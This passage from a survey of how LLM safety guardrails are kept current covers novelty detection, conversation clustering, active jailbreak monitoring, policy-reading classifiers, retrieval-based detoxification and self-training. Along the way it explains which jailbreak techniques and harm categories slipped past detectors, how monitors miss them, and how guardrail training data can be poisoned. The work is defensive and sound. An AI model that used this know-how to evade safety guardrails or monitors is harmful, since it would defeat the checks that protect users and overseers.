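Ming and colleagues later tried AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. Its F1 was between 92.5 and 94.5 on three new jailbreak techniques. On two new categories of harmful content, it scored 18.80 for misinformation about which country a territory belongs to and 70.05 for misinformation that could lead to physical harm. The detector had not flagged anything in either category, so the guardrail never updated, and these two scores are those of the original model. Even 70.05 is poor, because a guardrail that blocked everything would score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

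The two categories were not hard to learn, since Sangfor's guardrail scored about 99 on each after training on examples of it. AdaptiveGuard failed because its detector did not flag them as new, so it never learned from them. Sangfor has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its researchers did help AdaptiveGuard on the other four threats by letting it learn from all the training examples, though its detector had flagged only 20–60% of them.

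*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers a general explanation. A detector of this kind tests whether an input produces unusual numbers inside the model, not whether the input comes from a new source. AdaptiveGuard's numbers come from a model trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones as people understood them at the time. If an everyday question contains a false claim about a border, the model may produce much the same numbers as it would for any other everyday question. According to the paper, some of these errors are irreducible. A lower threshold would flag a few more of the harmful prompts but cause many more false alarms.

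Requests for betting advice are also ordinary in form, but the detector flagged them, and AdaptiveGuard reached an F1 of 86.35. The vocabulary of betting may have been unusual enough in itself. Such a detector can therefore catch some new categories, but a team cannot know in advance which ones it will miss.

### Measuring novelty of meaning

Sangfor's own system also looks for unfamiliar content, but measures distance in meaning with a separate model. This embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how similar they are:

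cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

To score a conversation x, the system compares its vector with that of every item in the guardrail's training data, keeps the ten closest items, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(x, xᵢ)], where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten closest training items

The following numbers are invented.

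| Conversation | Similarity to the ten closest training items | Mean similarity | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a bank card | 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Request for gambling help | 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56, 0.54, 0.53, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The same request, after training on gambling | 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

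Averaging over ten neighbours keeps one stray example from hiding a new topic. If the training data contained a single gambling request with a similarity of 0.95, and the other nine neighbours averaged 0.55, the score would be 0.41, compared with 0.05 if only the nearest neighbour were used.

To set the threshold, the system scores each training item against all the others and takes the 99th percentile of these scores. With 200,000 items, 2,000 would score above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.30 in this example, the system would keep the first gambling request and ignore the question about the card. Sangfor recalculates the threshold for every new version of the guardrail, because the training data has grown and now includes content that used to be new.

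A high score is weak evidence by itself. Even if live traffic matched the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 1,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100,000. The system therefore groups high-scoring conversations into clusters and passes a cluster to the security staff only when it has at least 30 members. The staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. If a bank launched a new savings account, for example, customers' questions about it might well form a large, harmless cluster.

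This minimum saves reviewers' time but delays the discovery of rare harms. On the same service, a harm that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would produce ten examples a day. If eight of them exceeded the threshold and the clusters carried over from day to day, the cluster would reach 30 on the fourth day. A harm that appears once in a million conversations would take more than a year to reach 30. Waiting for 30 examples would be unacceptable for something like help with building a weapon, so a team would need another signal.

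Ming and colleagues expect new categories to differ greatly in meaning from the training data, even when their wording is ordinary. This is plausible for gambling but less obvious for a false territorial claim inside a trivial question, because the score covers the whole conversation, and the rest of it may resemble thousands of harmless ones. Their main results do not separate the threats found by this score from those reported by customers, so it is unclear how much the score adds.

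### What clusters can reveal

Clustering can also group different kinds of harm together. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) studied advertisements for illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results. Ordinary clustering put hacking, counterfeiting and fraud in one cluster and surrogacy, gambling and pornography in another. A reviewer would not easily spot a new kind of harm in either cluster.

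The researchers did better by having a language model name the illegal activity in each text and then group the names. Without a list of known categories, the model produced 2,909 names and merged them into clusters that included eight new categories, among them usury and illegal immigration. When the prompt included the list, the model produced only 197 names and two new categories, even though it was allowed to add its own. Showing a model (or presumably a human reviewer) the existing categories seems to make it less likely to identify new ones.

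"New" here only means absent from the researchers' list of twelve; software piracy, another of the eight, is an old problem. The instructions also assumed that each text promoted something illegal, which is not true of most live traffic. When Wu and colleagues used the same language model to find illegal promotions in unfiltered tweets, it caught 92.4% of them, but its precision was 68.7%, so nearly a third of the tweets it flagged were not illegal promotions. The model is also slower than a small classifier.

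Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, clusters the summaries, and has the model write a title for each cluster. Analysts can then look through the titles, so content does not have to look unfamiliar for them to find it. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of an example run at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Clusters of conversations can reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and the company removed them. Staff also ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections, when they expected forms of misuse they could not list in advance.

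Clio can also be used to find what existing classifiers miss. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, or had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. This comparison could expose ordinary-looking harm of the kind that got past AdaptiveGuard, provided the language model rates it as concerning. If the model misses the same harm as the classifiers, both numbers will be low and the cluster will not stand out.

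Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can misread slang and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Safety investigations also give users less privacy than ordinary research does. In research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, but safety investigations drop this protection and can trace results to individual users. Anthropic limits access to a small number of staff and does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

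### Checking what the model produced

The remaining signal is the model's output. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduces active monitoring, which detects jailbreaks by their effect on a model. The system runs only when a moderation classifier flags the model's response as harmful. It then tests whether the suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful requests that it would normally refuse. If this works for several different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak, whatever the prompt looks like.

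At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but that matters less because the model had already resisted many of them. A detector trained on examples, and retrained every week on its own labels, did clearly better on these familiar attacks, missing only 0.2% at the same false positive rate.

But active monitoring did better than the trained detector on two kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Among prompts that led to harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The two methods also complement each other on more familiar attacks. Of the jailbreaks that the trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those, or about 43% of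 all the misses.

The repeated tests take too much computation to run on every prompt, so the method runs them only after a harmful response. By then the user may already have read the response. The method would also raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless prompts, and Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain a detector automatically.

Active monitoring finds new ways of getting a model to produce known kinds of harmful content. It starts only when a moderation classifier flags something, so it misses any kind of harm the classifier can't detect. A response that repeats a false claim about a border would probably pass as harmless, as the prompt did with AdaptiveGuard. For new categories of harm, the more promising signals are objections from people and descriptions of the content by language models that aren't limited to a fixed list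 of categories.

Both can be wrong, and people can manipulate them. If 30 similar conversations automatically started training, someone could send 30 harmless questions about a political opponent, perhaps with a few abusive ones mixed in, and hope that the guardrail would learn to block the whole subject. Sangfor therefore requires its staff to confirm every threat before training begins. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step, although it takes about two hours each time, because it keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison.

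## Updating without retraining by changing written rules or stored examples

When a team confirms a new harm or its employer rewrites a policy, the team usually collects examples and retrains the classifier. Some systems can be updated without retraining. If a classifier takes the written policy as part of its input, a team can update it by editing that text. Goodtriever, a system by Pozzobon and colleagues, steers a language model's choice of words by looking up stored passages as the model writes, so a team can update it by adding or deleting passages.

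### Putting the policy in the input

An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that instead takes the policy itself and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 29 October 2025, and anyone can download the weights.

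In the notation used earlier, an ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), while a policy-reading classifier estimates p(y|x, s), where s is the text of the policy. For the policy-reading classifier, a rule change only changes s, and the relation between policy, content and label can stay the same. The estimate may still be poor if the new policy is unlike any in the training data, much as an ordinary classifier does poorly on new slang.

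In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and added an exception for allegations of mental illness. A platform that screened comments with a policy-reading classifier under Meta's earlier rules could make the same change by adding the exception to the list of permitted content. It would not have to relabel its archive before the new rule took effect, but it would still need some correctly labelled comments to check the result.

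Adding the exception alone would probably not be enough, because the policy's broad ban would still cover the same comments. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict and to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually". It also recommends including four to six short examples close to the boundary between allowed and banned content. Here, one example could be a comment that calls gay people mentally ill, marked as allowed, and another could be an insult to gay people that the policy still bans.

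The guide also suggests testing a draft policy on content before adopting it. A team could have a model apply the old and new versions to the same posts, then have people read only the posts where the verdicts differ. This would have considerably narrowed the search for outdated labels after the exemptions for Xiaohongshu described earlier, provided the model applied both versions well.

OpenAI uses an internal version of the model, called Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

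### Training a model to follow a supplied policy

Any capable language model can take a policy in its prompt, but developers usually train the model further for this task. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method in more detail in *RSafe*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 10,000 public examples, half of them harmful. Each training prompt lists 18 harm categories and includes a text to judge. The model must write its reasoning before answering "safe" or "unsafe".

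Nobody marks the reasoning itself. The reward depends only on the format and the final answer:

ρ = w·f + (1 − w)·c

Here f is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise, c is 1 if the format and the verdict are both correct, and w sets the relative importance of f and c. The model writes four answers to each example. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

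For example, suppose w is 0.1 and, of four answers, two are fully correct, one is in the right format but wrong, and one ignores the format. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.525. Subtracting the average gives advantages of +0.475 for each correct answer, −0.425 for the wrong answer in the right format, and −0.525 for the one that ignores the format. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. On BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot responses, this training raised F1 from 71.7 to 83.2.

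However, a model can earn the full reward without using the policy if the list of categories is the same in every training prompt, as it seems to have been here.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, dealt with this problem more directly when they trained an image classifier. They wrote six questions for each training image, and in one of them they deleted the definition of the image's category. The correct response to that question was to decline to classify the image, so a model that answered from memory would get it wrong.

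### Unfamiliar categories

A guardrail with fixed categories can miss a harm that none of them covers. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to move into an abandoned ski lodge, pay no rent, and avoid being noticed. The benchmark labels this criminal planning. ShieldGemma, a Google guardrail trained on only four categories (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content), let it through.

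Adding the missing rule to the prompt may not help, because training on a single policy can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested QwenGuard, an image guardrail fine-tuned on a single policy. When they asked it how many cars were approaching in a photograph and told it to answer with a single letter, it wrote a safety assessment of the street. Its average score on four tests of general ability was 36.0, against 56.9 for a Qwen model of similar size without the guardrail fine-tuning. It also flagged a revolver in a museum-style display under a policy that expressly allowed historical exhibits.

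Zheng and colleagues tested whether RSafe could use an unfamiliar policy by running it on WildGuardTest, a set of about 1,700 prompts that they had not used in training. They ran it once with RSafe's own 18 categories and once with WildGuardTest's categories.

| Guardrail | F1, all prompts | F1, plain prompts | F1, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 48.2 | 59.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama Guard | 77.2 | 87.2 | 60.9 |
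| RSafe, own categories | 77.2 | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| RSafe, the test's categories | 82.3 | 89.9 | 71.7 |

Changing the text in the prompt raised F1 by 5 points without any training. The published accuracy and F1 scores for the two kinds of prompt imply that recall rose from about 66% to 76%, while the false positive rate rose from about 3.5% to 6.5%. On a service where harmful prompts are rare, nearly twice as many false alarms might outweigh the gain in recall.

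The test is also weak evidence about new harms, since RSafe's own list already covered much of what WildGuardTest contains. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the question "What is the home address of Clark Kent (Superman)?", which the dataset treats as a request for private information. They describe this risk as missing from RSafe's original categories, but privacy is one of the 18. The gain may have come mostly from matching the test's particular definitions. That would still be useful after a rule change, or when moving to a new platform. (Many readers would also call the Superman question harmless, so some of the "harm" that RSafe learned to catch is debatable.)

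Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision on eight categories they treated as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. They gave each model a definition of the category and four examples in words, since harmful images are hard to collect. They report that SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o and another large general-purpose model, and much better than the guardrails LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3. But SafeVision's training definitions already mentioned alcohol, drugs, guns, fires and bullying, so at most three of the eight categories were new to it. The comparison mainly shows that training had not ruined SafeVision's ability to follow a prompt.

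Model size also mattered. The version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved with up to four examples, then got worse as more were added. The version with 2 billion parameters kept assigning images to its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones. A small, fast classifier may therefore be unable to use an edited policy.

Another of Xu and colleagues' results gives a reason not to blame every failure on missing categories. LLaVAGuard recognised 91% of the images in a cigarette dataset and none in a weapons dataset, although SafeVision's definitions put both in the same category. All 89 images in the weapons dataset showed weapons, so a single systematic error could have caused LLaVAGuard to miss them all.

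### The same images under five policies

A more direct test keeps the content fixed and changes the policy. Piao and colleagues built such a test, SafeEditBench, from 62 pairs of images. Each pair is a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The first permits everything, the second allows sexual content but bans several other things, the third and fourth are close to ordinary platform rules, and the fifth prohibits even a kiss.

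The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model for images and text, on one policy at a time and tested them on all five. They used either fine-tuning on correct answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts as in RSafe. Their own guardrail, SafeGuard-VL, is also a version of Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives F1 for every policy except policy 1, where it gives accuracy because no image is harmful under that policy.

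| Model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no further training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| QwenGuard | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL, best version | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

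Piao and colleagues conclude that training on an extreme policy ruins performance on the others, but their results show this only for fine-tuning on policy 1. Every label under that policy is "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" every time. Fine-tuning on policy 5 lowered scores by about 7 points on policy 1 and 1 point on policy 2, and raised them slightly on policies 3 and 4. Reinforcement learning changed scores little in either direction.

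The untrained model's results are more worrying, because it flagged more than half of the images under policy 1, when it should have passed them all. The much higher scores under policy 5 mean little, because 59% of the images break that policy. A program that flagged every image would have a precision of 59% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 74.2, and only the model fine-tuned on policy 5 beat that. The models seem to have relied largely on a general notion of harm that happens to resemble policy 4.

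SafeGuard-VL hardly changed this. Its best version scored 49.4 overall, against 48.7 for the untrained model, a negligible difference on so few images. On UnsafeBench, which tests a single policy, another version scored 72.2, against 41.7 for the untrained model. The training therefore produced a much better detector of commonly prohibited images, but there is little sign that the model learned to follow whatever policy it was given.

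*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a measure that exposes this problem. It pairs cases that have the same image but policies requiring opposite verdicts, and it counts a pair only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it gets exactly half of the cases right but scores zero on pairs. A team could run the same check before a rule change by collecting content that should get different verdicts under the old and new rules.

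### Long policies and exceptions

Real policies contain many rules, and models apply them unevenly. In *SafePyramid* (2026), nearly all the models did worse when the rules contained exceptions and conditions than when each rule stood alone, and worse still when the policy's whole framework was unfamiliar. GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the benchmark's main score, at 54.2%. Newer models may do better, but exceptions are common in real revisions, including Meta's and those written for Xiaohongshu.

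The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23.6% when it had to apply a whole policy at once and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. The model could evidently apply many of the individual rules, and much of its difficulty was in finding the relevant ones and combining them.

OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt caused a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. Its guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a page at most), although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. In one internal test, the model had to judge each text under several policies and got credit only if every verdict was right. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5. A model can score this low and still be fairly accurate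 on each policy. If it were right 86% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, it would score 0.86⁵, or 47%.

Splitting a policy into separate rules is therefore worth trying, but a policy with 20 rules would need 20 judgments for every post. A ban also has to stay with its exceptions, as Meta's policy illustrates.

### Cost, and the need to name the harm

Writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety check. Longer prompts add to the delay, so each addition to the policy can slow every later decision. SafeVision, for example, took 0.31 seconds per image without examples and 0.77 seconds with four. *LPG* (2026) proposes a guardrail that does most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words, which should be faster.

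OpenAI also saves time by running small, fast classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sending only the content they select to the slower Safety Reasoner. However, this can keep a policy edit from taking effect. If a team adds a rule on gambling and no first-stage classifier selects requests about gambling, Safety Reasoner will never receive them. The team would have to retrain the first stage or send Safety Reasoner a broader sample of traffic.

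A written policy also covers only harms that somebody has thought to describe. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that RSafe depends on users being able to identify and express what they want to prevent. For example, someone first had to recognise the pattern in the misinformation about territory that got past Sangfor's guardrail. Sangfor then prepares examples for training. Writing a rule could be quicker, but a team without examples could not tell whether the rule worked.

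OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For an urgent harm, it makes sense to edit the policy first, then collect data for a dedicated classifier while the edited policy is in use.

### Goodtriever and its two stores

Goodtriever (2023) acts while a language model is still writing its answer. It keeps one store of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments, with each comment split into many entries. Each entry pairs a token with a list of numbers that summarises the text before it.

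Before the language model writes a token, Goodtriever summarises the text so far in the same way and finds the 1,024 closest entries in each store. An entry at distance d supports its own next token with weight exp(−d/T). In most experiments the constant T was 100, so an entry at distance 50 had a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 150 had a weight of 0.22. Adding up the weights for each token gives one set of probabilities from the non-toxic store, p⁺, and another from the toxic store, p⁻. The corresponding scores, z⁺ and z⁻, go into the formula given earlier, softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), which amounts to

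p(next token) ∝ p_LM · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

where p_LM is the language model's own probability. If a token is equally likely in both stores, the ratio is 1 and the stores leave its score alone. This matters for ordinary words, which appear in toxic and non-toxic comments alike. In a variant without the non-toxic store, toxicity was almost as low, but the text became much less fluent.

Suppose the model has only two possible next words, the first of which is an insult. Its own scores are z = (2, 1), the non-toxic store gives z⁺ = (1, 1.5), and the toxic store gives z⁻ = (2.5, 0.5). The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is (−1.5, 1).

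| α | Combined scores | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 73% |
| 0.5 | (1.25, 1.5) | 44% |
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 18% |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 2% |

Pozzobon and colleagues used α = 2 in most experiments. In this example, that value makes the insult a rare choice instead of the likely one.

A team that learned of a new insult could add comments containing it to the toxic store, and those comments would affect the next token the model generated. After a rule change, the team could delete newly allowed passages from the toxic store or move them to the other one. It would still have to find those passages, but it would not have to train anything.

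### Results with large and small stores

The main test used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings, and Google's Perspective scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings. Goodtriever lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. The share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 25% to 4%.

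These results came from stores of 9.4 million toxic tokens and 41.7 million non-toxic ones. Far less material is available for a new harm at first, so the results with small stores matter more here. When the researchers kept only 640,000 toxic and 857,000 non-toxic tokens, expected maximum toxicity was still 0.22. In a smaller test with 100 openings, a toxic store of 10,000 tokens, or about 280 comments of average length for the dataset, gave 0.23 or 0.24. But the text became repetitive when the toxic store had fewer than 500,000 tokens, so a team with only a few hundred examples would get less toxic but more repetitive text.

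Stores that Perspective had labelled automatically did even better than those labelled by people, with scores of 0.18 and 0.19. This result is less impressive because Perspective also scored the output. A store built from its labels steers the model away from whatever Perspective counts as toxic, including text it wrongly counts as toxic.

### Adding five groups of comments in turn

Pozzobon and colleagues also tested whether Goodtriever could take on new kinds of abuse while keeping its earlier protection. They sorted toxic news comments into five groups, about politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians, with between 1,284 and 2,389 comments in each. They then added the groups to the toxic store one at a time and left the non-toxic store unchanged.

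For comparison, the researchers used DExperts, an earlier method with a similar formula that takes z⁺ and z⁻ from two extra language models, one trained on non-toxic text and the other on toxic text. In one version, they retrained the toxic model from scratch on all the groups so far each time a new one arrived. In the other, they continued training it on the new group alone. The table gives expected maximum toxicity after all five groups, using 200 toxic comments from each group as openings.

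| Method | Politics | Muslims | Race | LGBTQ | Christians | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| DExperts, trained group by group | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on everything | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Goodtriever achieved nearly 90% of the reduction from full retraining without training anything. With the large stores from the main experiment, it reached 0.33, compared with 0.32 for DExperts, which was trained on data from the same collection. Most of the toxicity that remained after the five updates therefore seems to come from a shortage of examples rather than a weakness in the lookup.

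The scores do not clearly support the researchers' explanation that forgetting caused the poor result of group-by-group training. If the groups arrived in the order shown, forgetting should have hurt politics most, yet politics shows the largest improvement over GPT-2 alone. Goodtriever does not forget in the usual sense, because adding entries changes neither the old ones nor the model's weights. However, new entries can still displace old ones from the nearest 1,024.

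The test does not show how Goodtriever would handle change over time, because all the comments came from one collection and the groups differ in subject, not date. The openings were also overtly abusive, so the test provides no evidence about coded language.

### Speed and later models

Goodtriever took 0.0189 seconds to generate 20 tokens, 77% longer than the 0.0107 seconds GPT-2 Large took alone. DExperts took 0.0334 seconds because it runs three language models of the same size.

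The method reduced toxicity by a relative 24% to 48% in models from three families with up to 6.9 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. These models were trained only to continue text, whereas current chatbots also learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A follow-up extended the method to several languages, but published tests on current chatbots are hard to find.

Goodtriever may not transfer easily, for practical reasons. At every step it needs the model's internal summary and its scores for possible next tokens, which a company that rents a model over the internet may not have. The extra time would also add up in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. Finally, a polite, fluent answer can contain dangerous instructions without a single toxic word. Judging such an answer requires considering its whole meaning, which a policy-reading classifier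 can attempt.

Replaceable examples can also steer a system in a simpler way, where people choose them in advance and the model receives all of them every time. SafeVision's four examples and the four to six in OpenAI's guide work this way, influencing a verdict without changing any weights.

OpenAI now also trains its main reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Those models learn the policy during training, so changing a rule presumably requires more training, even if Safety Reasoner can apply the new text immediately.

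## Gathering enough fresh data to learn a new harm

A team that edits a written policy needs some labelled examples to check the edit, and many more to train a small, fast classifier for the new harm. According to Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), collecting and labelling the thousands or even millions of examples for one classifier typically took several months. Meta had just deployed Few-Shot Learner, a system it said could start acting on a new type of content within weeks.

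Meta trained Few-Shot Learner first on billions of general examples of language, then on violating and borderline posts it had labelled over the years, and finally on short texts explaining a new policy. Developers could give the system a policy description alone, add fewer than 50 examples, or fine-tune it on a small dataset. To classify a post, the system added a sentence such as "This is hate speech" and predicted whether that sentence followed from the post. Adding a category therefore required only a new sentence, much as the policy-reading classifiers described above require only a new rule.

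Meta tried the system on veiled threats and on posts that discouraged Covid-19 vaccination, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?" Meta reported that people saw less of this content after the launch, but did not say by how much. Hate speech also declined, but Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* attributes part of the decline to other technology and to changes in the News Feed, so the system's contribution is unclear.

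Expert labels were still slow to produce in 2025. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process at Meta. Policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several more weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar burden on short-video platforms, where any new issue or change in the guidelines required a new human-labelled dataset and retraining the model from scratch.

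### Generating variants of a single example

Developers can need fewer labels if they have a language model write more examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a guardrail could block a jailbreak strategy after its developers had seen the strategy succeed once. The six strategies they used included writing the harmful request in a cipher and filling the prompt with invented cases of a model answering harmful questions.

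For each strategy, the researchers gave a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 one successful jailbreak and told it to summarise how the jailbreak worked, then write another in the same style for a different harmful request. They did this 1,000 times per strategy. Then they fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the observed jailbreaks, the generated variants and ordinary prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

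After the update, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered kinds. In the cipher strategy, for example, the original attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. If 48% of attacks had succeeded before the update, fewer than 0.2% of attacks of the same kind and fewer than 3.2% of altered attacks would succeed after it.

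When the researchers trained the guardrail only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%. Training on 1,000 variants per strategy reduced it to about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest had a much smaller effect, lowering attack success by about 40%.

These results apply to content changes. Every variant kept the form of a known jailbreak and requested a familiar kind of harm, so the experiment does not show that one example is enough for a new category. The guardrail refused only slightly more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but this result may be too favourable because the guardrail's harmless training examples also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the training probably adapted the guardrail to that collection. They also warn against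 relying on this method where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because somebody has to notice a successful attack before the update can begin.

Later guardrails get their training data in different ways. AdaptiveGuard learns from individual jailbreaks without generating variants. Yang and colleagues found that it reached its best detection rate on a new attack type after between 2 and 38 prompts, with a median of 2. It needed more prompts for requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu. The median is low partly because AdaptiveGuard had already been trained on other jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues start from at least 30 confirmed examples of a jailbreak technique before they generate more. The guardrail in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously on attacks from an automated attacker that keeps evolving. Its recall averaged 95.0% on nine benchmarks, but recall does not measure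 how many harmless prompts it blocks.

Generating variants also multiplies any mistake in the original examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how an attacker who plants a few bad examples can make the resulting classifier block harmless prompts or let harmful ones through. Someone should therefore check each example before a model generates variants of it, which takes little work for one example or even 30.

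### Ten months of jailbreaks

A detector can also label its own training data. Piet and colleagues tested this on JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 reusable jailbreaks from archived copies of the site and drew ten a day at random. Half the time they favoured those with the most votes, assuming that novices choose what is popular. Otherwise they favoured those gaining votes fastest, as experienced users might. Another 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, after the researchers relabelled the data by hand. They added a different harmful request to nearly every jailbreak. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. The researchers checked 1,200 of these that had led to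 toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

The timeline is therefore partly simulated, because it uses votes as a proxy for use. It may also understate how sharply jailbreaks changed, because the 76 jailbreaks from the website appear about 40 times each on average. A detector that has learned one of them has a good chance of encountering it again.

Even so, a fixed detector went out of date. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of labelled data and left it unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

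The researchers then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled every new prompt, and they added those prompts to the training data without checking the labels. They trained a new detector on everything collected so far and used it to label the next week's prompts. For comparison, they also retrained another detector every week on correct human labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice.

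At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period. The self-trained detector caught 99.7%, the same as the one with human labels, and needed no human labels after the first month. In the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

A detector can learn new signs of harm from data it labelled itself. Suppose it has learned that the phrase "Developer Mode" usually signals a jailbreak, and people begin adding a new phrase to the same prompts. The detector still recognises these prompts by the old phrase, so they enter the training data with the right label, and the next detector learns both phrases. It then has a good chance of catching a prompt that uses only the new phrase. This works only if the old and new wording appear together for a while and the team retrains the detector during that time. The wording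 overlaps in this way when content changes slowly, but may not when it changes suddenly.

### When self-training stops helping

The researchers varied the amount of initial labelled data, how often they retrained, how much data they used each time, and the model. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

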